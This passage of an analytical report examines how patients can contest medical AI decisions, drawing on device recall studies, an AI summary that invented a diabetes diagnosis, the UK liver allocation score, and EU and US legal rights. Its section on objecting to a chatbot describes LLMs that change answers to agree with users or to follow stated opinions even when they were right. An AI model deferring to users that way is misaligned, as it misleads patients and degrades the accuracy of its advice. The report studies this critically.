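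Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is about as close as public records come to testing whether selling a product on thin evidence leads to trouble later. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for the same link in the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had audited:

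| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap shrank a lot when they accounted for other features of the devices. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, but the uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the difference between them. The link between missing evidence and recalls is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

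Whether a product included hardware was a stronger predictor of recall. Companies had recalled 12% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2% of software-only products. Some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with AI. But companies can often correct software with updates they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those updates.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

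In the summer of 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diabetes entry in his record. When they read the notes together, they found a summary written by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health.

The summary listed him as having type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and included medications with doses. He had gone to the hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary didn't mention. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

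A member of staff checked the summary, as required. According to the National Health Service (NHS), this person noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The NHS called it "a one-off case of human error", but that describes only the last step, after the tool had invented the diagnosis.

The case is better evidence about cause than any of the TruDi reports, because every step from the false summary to the unnecessary invitation is known. It doesn't show how often such errors happen. Measuring that requires checking many summaries, as was done with Epic's tool. The harm was slight, though a doctor who relied on the record in an emergency might have given the patient the wrong treatment.

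Opacity had little to do with this error. The record clearly showed that Annie had written the summary, and nobody needed to know how the tool worked to see that the diagnosis was false. The mistake was caught because the patient knew his own medical history and the nurse was willing to doubt the record. An 85-year-old with heart disease and a long list of prescriptions might not have noticed one invented diagnosis among several real ones.

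### Injuries that nobody reports

All of these reports exist because someone suspected the device. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons hospital staff don't report device problems in general: they may not know how, may work where reporting is uncommon, or may not realize that a device played a part.

Opacity makes this last reason more likely. When Epic's old sepsis model gave no alert at Michigan Medicine, the doctor had no wrong answer to look at. If the patient then got antibiotics too late, the doctor would see the kind of late diagnosis that was common long before hospitals had such models, so nobody would have a reason to file a report, even where the rules require one.

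Some errors also can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues describe a model that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That case doesn't show that the model is wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. But if the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. No individual doctor would see this pattern, and the FDA's form for reporting an event has no place to record it.

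The database is therefore likely to overrepresent errors that people can see, such as a misplaced instrument or a mislabeled body part, and to miss many that are harder to notice. Ren and colleagues found that 22 of the 43 recalled AI devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched, which gives some sign of how much the database misses. Some matches may have failed because product names differed, but this is still a bad result for a system meant to give early warning.

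Opacity can also produce false accusations. If nobody can tell whether a model contributed to an injury, a patient or lawyer may blame it just because it was in use, and publicity about AI makes this more likely. The number of reports could therefore be too high for a well-known product and too low for one that works unnoticed.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months, covering changes in how hospitals use a device and how well it performs across groups of patients. These updates could reveal faults that no single doctor would notice, but only if hospitals recorded which model was running, what it showed and what happened to the patient afterwards.

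## What a person needs in order to contest a model's conclusion

The man in London could dispute his diabetes diagnosis because he knew he didn't have diabetes. Most patients can't check a model's conclusion that way. If a model rates a woman as being at high risk of heart failure, she can't tell from how she feels whether it's right. If she suspects a mistake, she needs grounds for her suspicion before anyone will look into it.

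### Four things to dispute

Ploug and Holm (2020) give the best-known account of those grounds in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*. They argue that patients should have a right to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis, and they list 13 items of information that patients need to exercise it. Developers and hospitals share the duty to supply this information, so the last column of this table gives only the most likely holder of each item.

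| What the patient disputes | What she can ask | Likeliest holder |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | What types of data the model used, and where they came from | Hospital |
| Bias | What data trained the model, who labeled them, and what tests for bias the developer ran | Developer |
| Performance | How accurate the model is, how anyone measured that, which inputs mattered most, what the alternative diagnoses are, and what would reopen the question | Developer for the tests, hospital for her own case |
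| Division of work | What the AI did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible | Hospital |

Ploug and Holm expect that most patients will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation and never ask for any of this. The only thing a hospital must always tell a patient is that a clinician used AI advice. It must also train staff to help any patient with an objection work out whether she has a case.

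These demands are weaker than Rudin's, since nobody has to be able to follow the model's calculation. Ploug and Holm conclude that contestability does not reduce accuracy. That seems right, but one demand, saying which inputs mattered most, is harder to meet than it looks. For a deep learning model, the answer comes from a heat map or an input ranking, which may be misleading.

Accuracy figures are also of limited use to an individual. A patient who learns that a model is right 90% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about her. Ploug and Holm therefore also ask for the alternative diagnoses and for what would change the conclusion.

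### Contesting and recourse

Contesting a decision means challenging it as wrong, while recourse means changing one's situation to get a better decision next time. Suppose a model recommends against operating on a patient because she weighs too much. If her recorded weight is correct, she can lose weight and come back, which is recourse. If a nurse typed 97 kilograms instead of 79, the decision was wrong from the start and the patient can contest it, whereas advice to diet would only delay her operation.

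Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse and contestation need different information. Recourse requires facts that a person can change, such as her weight, while complaints of unfair treatment are often about facts that she can't change, such as her age or race. Offering recourse also presupposes that the original decision was sound, so an institution that offers nothing else puts the burden on the patient even when the institution made the mistake.

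### "The result would have differed if..."

A counterfactual explanation shows how the output would have changed if some inputs had been different. Software typically produces one by searching for the smallest change to the patient's data that would reverse the decision. This takes little computation and doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, and a patient can understand the result.

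Huang and Grote ask whether such explanations make a decision contestable. By their definition, a decision is contestable if a person is given information they can use to demand that it be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. For simplicity, they assume that the decision is fully automated, which is unusual in hospitals.

Even by this modest standard, counterfactuals often fall short. Many of them are true of the same decision, and an institution can pick one that doesn't embarrass it. A patient could be told that she would have qualified with better blood results, when she would also have qualified if she were a man. Checking every suspect feature separately isn't enough either, because two features may matter only in combination. If there are *k* such features, each with one alternative value, the number of counterfactuals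 to check is

$$2^k - 1$$

That is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

Their medical example is Yaojun, an invented vegan whom a model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows a fair amount about diet, iron and his own disease.

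Thalassemia itself can cause anemia and fatigue, which weakens the example. A reviewer might accept Yaojun's objection to the model's reasoning and still agree that he is at high risk. The counterfactual gives him good grounds to request a review, though it does little to show that the conclusion should be reversed.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone who could ask thousands might reconstruct the model or extract private data.

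### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set a higher standard. They want evidence that should make the decision maker reverse the decision, according to its own principles. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose risk is above a threshold τ. The model estimates the risk from the recorded data, so the hospital treats a patient if

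$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is what the record contains and $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate. The decision is mistaken if the true risk, given the true data, is on the other side of τ from the estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods can't establish that a decision is mistaken. If a counterfactual conflicts with common sense, and common sense is right, the model must be wrong about someone similar to the patient, but it may still be right about her.

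They identify three kinds of evidence that can do better. The first is an error in the data. If a nurse shows that the oxygen sensor had slipped, and the corrected reading brings the score below the threshold, the hospital has no good reason to keep the original decision. The second is relevant evidence that the model never considered. The CORONET users who saw that a patient had complications of cancer treatment had such evidence, because the model assessed only COVID-19.

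The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular patient. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models flag her and 30 don't. If she should be flagged, 30% of the models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 70% are. The hospital's model is in effect a random pick from the 100, so its chance of being wrong about her is at least 30%. In general,

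$$P(\text{wrong}) \geq \min(\text{share that flag her},\ \text{share that do not})$$

This is a strong argument for a review, but a 30% chance of error is hardly enough to reverse the decision without one. Agreement among the models proves much less, because if all 100 flag her, the formula gives a minimum chance of error of zero even though they may all have learned the same shortcut.

The two 2026 papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Huang and Grote ask what should start a review, Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should settle it, and both would give people limited access to query the model. They differ more over the relationship between the parties, which Huang and Grote treat as adversarial, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct decision. That assumption fits a hospital ward fairly well but is much less plausible when an insurer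 would have to pay for the care.

### How Britain allocates livers

These theories are easier to judge against a real decision. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for allocating livers. For most patients, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score and offers the liver to whoever scores highest. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the score uses 21 facts about the recipient and 7 about the donor.

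Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the score combines two statistical models built from transplant records. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list and the other how long she would survive after a transplant. The score is the difference, but it counts only the next five years:

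$$\text{benefit} = E[\min(T_{\text{transplant}}, 5)] - E[\min(T_{\text{no transplant}}, 5)]$$

where *T* is survival time in years. Two invented patients show what the cap does:

| | Years alive out of the next 5, without transplant | With transplant | Benefit in the score | Benefit over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 30 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 years | 30 years |
| Man aged 65 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 years | 10 years |

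The man gets the liver, although the woman would gain three times as many years of life.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose a five-year cap because longer follow-up data were not readily available. With the cap, predicted survival after a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, so the score mostly measures how likely someone is to die without one. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people.

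BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. That gap doesn't prove unfairness, since younger patients may be better able to survive the wait. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a more troubling finding from a 2024 modeling study, that some older patients too well to qualify for the waiting list would still have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

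### What a patient could have challenged

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she found out about the score by accident, her liver doctors knew very little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. Doctors could not override the score, and there was no way to appeal it.

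Enough of the formula was public for a team led by the surgeon Ewen Harrison to build an online calculator, which Meredith used to see how younger patients scored. A patient can change only the age in the calculator and see whether the score changes. This answers the kind of counterfactual question Huang and Grote recommend asking, and the patient doesn't need to know the formula's details.

Recourse would not have helped her. She couldn't make herself older, and the score mostly measures the risk of dying without a transplant, so the main way to raise it is to get sicker. Correcting her data could have helped only if something in her record was wrong.

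Her best argument was probably that the score didn't do what its owner said it would. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme is expected to increase the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers, but the cap ignores most of the years that a 31-year-old stands to gain. This argument holds the authority to its stated aim, as Freiesleben and colleagues would.

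However, the argument is about the rule and applies to every young patient on the list. Huang and Grote treat whether a model should be in use at all as a separate question from contesting one decision. Moving Meredith up the list would also have moved someone else down, and that person deserves a fair hearing too. A challenge would be pointless once the liver was in another patient.

An appeal about priority therefore has to come before the offer. In the United States, a transplant program that thinks a patient's score understates the urgency can ask a national board for an exception, according to UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*. The patient still depends on her doctors to make the request.

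The liver score also had a fault that patients could hardly have found on their own. It predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, used the case to argue for transparency.

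The score uses regression models, the kind Rudin recommends. But it used separate sets of models for patients with and without cancer, so the problem did not show up in either set of weights. Researchers had to run simulated patients through both sets to see it. Even a simple formula therefore needs to be tried out as well as read.

### The authority's reply and the review

A scheme can reduce total deaths and still give too little weight to what young patients stand to lose. NHS Blood and Transplant told BBC News that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. The second claim has good support, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, though they suspect that sharing livers nationally accounts for some of the improvement.

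The authority updated the score's estimates on October 4, 2022, in a revision meant to correct the problem with cancer patients, but the five-year cap remained. In March 2025 a wider review was under way, and the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) asked patients for their views.

According to PSC Support's response, *NLOS*, a draft of the review recommended an appeals process, a score calculator, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often affects younger adults. It argues that an appeal can't work unless patients can see and understand their scores. It also complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

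Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter about the cancer problem, so a critic of the score is now helping to replace it. This is good for future patients, but it came ten years after the first warning about the cap, which is longer than anyone who needs a liver can wait.

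### When a second opinion is independent

A patient who can't get a model's score changed may still be able to ask another doctor, or another model, to look at her case. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues more generally that people subject to AI decisions need a "credible second look", with an accessible way to object, an impartial reviewer and an effective remedy. The reviewer also has to be able to catch mistakes that the model missed, which depends on how independent the reviewer is of the model.

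Suppose a model and a radiologist each miss 20% of cancers. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{model misses}) \times P(\text{radiologist misses} \mid \text{model misses})$$

If a model and a radiologist each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of cancers go undetected. If the radiologist misses 60% of the cancers that the model misses, perhaps because those tumors are faint, 12% go undetected. The second reading still helps, but it leaves three times as many cancers undetected as it would if the errors were unrelated.

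Errors can be related for reasons other than the difficulty of the case. A radiologist who sees the model's answer first may search less carefully, as the eye-tracking study of mammograms suggests. A false entry in a record will mislead both doctors who rely on it. A reviewer who works for the organization that made the decision may be reluctant to reverse it.

A second model may be less independent than a second doctor. Two products can run on the same LLM under different names, and two models trained on the same hospital's X-rays can learn the same shortcut. Another liver score built from the same five-year data would probably have repeated the bias against younger patients. Disagreement between similar models is a useful warning, but their agreement offers little reassurance because they may share the same error.

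The best second opinion would come from someone who examines the patient or the original scan, reaches a conclusion before learning the first opinion, and then compares the two. Given the results of the trial by Everett and colleagues, it is still uncertain how much this order helps.

### Objecting to a chatbot

Anyone can object to a chatbot's answer immediately and for free, but the reply can be hard to interpret. If the answer changes, the objection may have exposed a mistake, or the chatbot may simply have agreed with the user.

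In two experiments described earlier, a friend's or a professor's opinion changed some of an LLM's answers without adding any facts. In both, the opinion came before the answer, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how an LLM responds to objections made afterward.

An LLM that changes its answers too easily when users object would do a lot of damage. Suppose an LLM is right in 80 cases out of 100, and drops its answer half the time when a user objects, whether or not the answer was right. If users object every time, it drops 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Even if all 10 wrong answers are replaced with correct ones, its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. An LLM that never changed its answer would keep all 20 mistakes, which is also bad for a user who has noticed one.

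In a good test, evaluators would challenge both right and wrong answers, sometimes with a new fact and sometimes only by disagreeing. They would report separately how often the model changed right answers and how often it changed wrong ones, because a single figure for how often it "corrects itself" would hide the cases where it abandoned a correct answer.

Until a chatbot has passed such a test, a patient learns little from telling it "I think you're wrong". She can learn more by adding a specific fact, such as a medication she forgot to mention, and asking whether it changes the advice. She can also ask again in a new conversation without giving her own opinion. A different answer would be a reason to see a doctor, but the same answer would not be an independent second opinion.

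### When contesting makes decisions worse

The same danger exists when a human hears the objection. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. Patients contest 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones, and reviewers reverse 80% of the contested wrong decisions but also 20% of the contested correct ones.

| Model's error rate | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net change |
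|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 18 | 30 more correct |
| 2% | about 10 | about 20 | 10 fewer correct |

With these rates, contesting improves accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time. A review procedure that works well for a mediocre model could therefore make an excellent one less accurate.

This objection is serious, but counting decisions ignores how much harm each mistake does. If correcting a wrong decision prevents a missed cancer, and spoiling a correct one leads to an extra scan, contesting could be worthwhile even in the second row. Hospitals can also improve the ratio of corrected decisions to spoiled ones by requiring some evidence before a review, such as an error in the data, and by choosing reviewers who rarely reverse correct decisions.

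Contesting also takes money and time. Ploug and Holm would have hospitals train staff to answer questions, Huang and Grote would add case workers, and Freiesleben and colleagues would have developers train many models to measure how much they disagree. Companies may object that answering patients' queries exposes trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution can't afford to support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them.

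Their reply is more convincing for an insurer's refusal than for a sepsis alert. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong has minutes to act and can't wait for a case worker. She needs to be able to override it at once, and to have someone examine the disagreement later. A patient refused rehabilitation may have days, but only if the insurer keeps paying for her care while it reviews the case.

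## Legal rights to an explanation, a human review or compensation

Even a patient with good grounds for an objection needs a legal right against the hospital or the software company to force it to respond. These rights differ a lot between the EU, the United States and Britain.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that is useful for comparing these rights. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell, tired and slightly confused. Triage software rates her as low risk for sepsis, so staff delay a senior doctor's review and see patients with higher scores first. Hours later she is in septic shock. The hospital finds that she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the model gives a lot of weight to a fast heart rate. Nobody can work out why it discounted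 her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

The case is slightly oversimplified, because in the version of NEWS that British hospitals now use, new confusion alone calls for an urgent review. A patient like her might therefore have a good complaint about the staff whatever the software did. But if the staff relied on the score, she will want to know why she waited, and she may want compensation for her injury. A human review would have helped her a great deal while she was still in the waiting room, but it is of little use to her now.

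### When a clinician signs the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception such as explicit consent allows such a decision, the person can generally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

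The word "solely" means the right may not cover this case, because a nurse who looks at the score and then places the woman in the queue has made the decision, at least formally. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox, because human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their legal claim to an explanation. European data protection authorities have said that a person who routinely applies an automated result, with no actual influence on it, doesn't count as human involvement. But the patient would have to prove what happened in the few seconds when the nurse looked at the screen.

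She has other rights whether or not the decision was automated. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which very probably includes the risk score, and Article 16 lets her have errors corrected. In October 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that patients can get a first copy of their medical records free of charge, even if they want it in order to sue. These rights give her the score and the readings behind it, but not how the model combined them.

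### A score that others rely on

A credit case may make Article 22 more useful. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score that predicted whether a loan applicant would repay, and the bank turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

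The emergency department has the same gap, since the nurse can't explain the score and the vendor can say it didn't make the decision. If courts applied the reasoning to hospitals, a low score that nearly always sends a patient to the back of the queue would count as an automated decision, even though a nurse acts on it.

The analogy depends on how closely staff follow the score. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Hospital logs could show how often nurses move patients ahead of where their scores place them. The woman's argument is strong if they do this for two patients in 1,000 and weak if they do it for 200. Sepsis alerts that staff mostly dismiss would surely fail the test. It is uncertain how far the ruling applies in medicine, but a hospital that lost this argument would also have to meet the GDPR's rule that automated decisions based on health data are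 allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Explanations and trade secrets

In a second credit case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which cited trade secrets when asked how it had reached its assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company making such an assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data in a form she can understand. Sending her the formula or describing every step is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

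That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, with the strengths and weaknesses described earlier. A patient who takes beta-blockers would learn a lot from "You would have been high risk with a heart rate of 110" but nothing from "You would have been high risk at the age of 80", even though both could be equally true.

When a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. So in the EU the vendor's refusal would not be final, but this part of the ruling applies to her case only if the triage score counts as an automated decision.

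The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still being negotiated in July 2026, when separate changes to AI law took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 and medical devices

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which applies even when a decision isn't solely automated, so a nurse's signature would not defeat a claim. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used the system to explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

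However, Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices qualify as high-risk through Annex I, a list of product safety laws that Article 86 does not mention. Ankolekar describes the right as applying to high-risk systems generally, and expects many medical AI systems to be high-risk because they are medical devices. But her opening example, a model that marks a lung nodule as probably cancerous, seems to fall outside the right unless it also has a use listed in Annex III.

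The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of health-related software that is and isn't high-risk under Annex III:

| What the software does | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Puts emergency patients in order, without clinical assessment or diagnosis | Yes |
| Invites people to public screening after checking their eligibility | Yes |
| Decides whether an application for health care needs closer examination | Yes |
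| Summarizes medical reports for an official who must check them | Exempt as a narrow task |
| Finds people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | No |
| Checks whether a health insurance claim is valid | No |

The woman's triage software estimated her risk of getting worse from sepsis, which closely resembles clinical assessment. Going by these examples, she could get an explanation from a hospital that used a simple queueing program, but perhaps not from one that used software to assess how ill she was. This is backwards, because there is more to explain about the second program.

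She could reply that Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems without excluding those that diagnose, and that one system can be on both lists. That is a decent argument, but only a court can settle the question. Even if she won, Article 86 would give her only an explanation. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to one. AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first.

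### The 2026 delay

The timetable further weakens Article 86. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems listed in Annex III now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, to comply, and medical devices have until August 2, 2028.

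The delay covers the main parts of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its right to an explanation appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. A hospital could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the delayed chapter, so no system is legally high-risk yet. A patient could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The hospital has a better argument in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to operators, including the hospitals that use them, only if the design later changes significantly. A single earlier sale is enough, so a company that sells its triage software to one hospital in 2027 can keep selling the same version in 2029 without meeting the new duties. A patient harmed in 2029 may then have no right under Article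 86. Software meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, which should help patients in some public hospitals. Elsewhere the rule gives companies a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even if it is bad.

The patient may also never learn that an AI system was used, and so may not know to ask about it. Article 26 of the Act requires those who use Annex III systems in decisions about people to inform the people concerned, but this duty is in the delayed chapter.

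The Omnibus also softened the rule on training. Employers originally had to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council justify the change partly by the burden on small companies. The original wording was better for a triage nurse who doesn't know that beta-blockers can mislead a model.

### Whether the AI Act will keep its duties for devices

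Medical devices may become exempt from most of the Act. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the Commission proposed a reform of device law in December 2025 under which AI devices would stay within the Act's scope but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements. Members of the European Parliament considered a similar amendment to the Omnibus in March 2026. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the amendment would leave devices with the "high-risk" label but without meaningful duties.

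The final Omnibus moved only machinery out of the high-risk regime, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the argument to continue in the reform of device law, and it has. On December 3, 2026, the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements it considers redundant between the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission write tailored rules for AI devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between December 14 and 17, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

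Five months earlier, the Parliament and the Council had written into the Omnibus that the AI Act complements device law "without duplicating" it. They also accepted that sector laws can sometimes give equal protection, and allowed the Commission to limit duties where they do. The disagreement is therefore about whether device law already deals well enough with problems like bias and unpredictable behavior, which could be checked requirement by requirement.

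Article 86 seems not to cover devices as such, so the woman would not lose a right to an explanation under this reform, but she might lose evidence. The Act requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and those logs could show what score she got and when. The health committee wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could preserve some of this evidence.

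### Compensation from the manufacturer

The new Product Liability Directive is the most promising route to compensation in the EU. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

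If the company put the triage software on the market in 2025, the 1985 rules apply. She would first have to argue that software is a product, and she would have none of the help described below.

First she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with measures to protect trade secrets. After that, the court can presume part of her case:

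| What she shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the injury |
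| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is aimed at opaque products, for which proving a defect or a causal link would otherwise be impossible. The claimant's task is still difficult, because she must show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

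A missed case is not in itself a defect, since even a sound model misses some ill patients. Suppose that a sound triage model would miss 20% of sepsis patients who take beta-blockers, and this one misses 50%. If the faulty model misses everyone the sound one would have missed, plus others, the chance that her own miss was due to the fault is

$$\frac{\text{faulty miss rate} - \text{sound miss rate}}{\text{faulty miss rate}} = \frac{50 - 20}{50} = 60\%$$

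If the faulty model missed only 30%, the figure would be 33%, and a court would have trouble calling the link likely. Either way, she would also need a doctor to testify that earlier treatment would have prevented her injury.

She can't do this calculation without test results for patients on beta-blockers, which only the company or the hospital could have, so the disclosure order may matter more than the presumptions. If nobody tested the model on such patients, there will be nothing to disclose, though a court might well count the lack of testing against the company.

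The directive applies to manufacturers and others who supply products, so a claim against the hospital over how it used the software would fall under national negligence law. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. It would have done little for this patient anyway, because it was not meant to cover harm that followed from a human's assessment of the output.

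### The American test for decision software

American patients have no general federal right to an explanation of a medical decision. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets them get copies of the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them and ask for corrections. Those records plausibly include a stored risk score, but HIPAA does not entitle patients to know how the model calculated it.

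Federal device law addresses opacity, but it protects the patient only indirectly. Since 2016, software that advises clinicians has been exempt from regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

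A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and kidney result behind the advice could qualify. A mammogram model could not qualify because it analyzes images, and the woman's triage software probably would not either, since under the FDA's guidance urgent decisions leave the clinician too little time for a review.

The FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the rest of the test. This spares developers from padding a list with bad options, but it also means more software will give a single recommendation without FDA review. In experiments, clinicians have readily followed wrong suggestions.

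The test gives companies a sensible incentive to make their software easier to check, because doing so can let them avoid regulation. But it depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's output, not on whether she does or would notice a fault. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had heat maps to review, and many still followed the biased model. Before buying software, a hospital could plant a few errors and count how many its own staff catch.

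Only the government can sue to enforce federal device law, so the patient would bring her claim under state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred most such claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. Nearly all AI devices are instead cleared through the 510(k) route, which generally doesn't shield manufacturers from these claims. Malpractice claims against her doctors also fall under state law.

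### Discrimination and disclosure rules in the United States

The woman would have a stronger federal claim if the model's error had been due to her race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which range from deep learning models to paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

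The duty to search would not have covered the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The general ban might still apply to such a model, but someone would first have to compare its scores with patients' health, as the researchers did. Taking beta-blockers is not a protected characteristic, so the rule would help this patient only if she could tie the error to one, such as her age or a disability.

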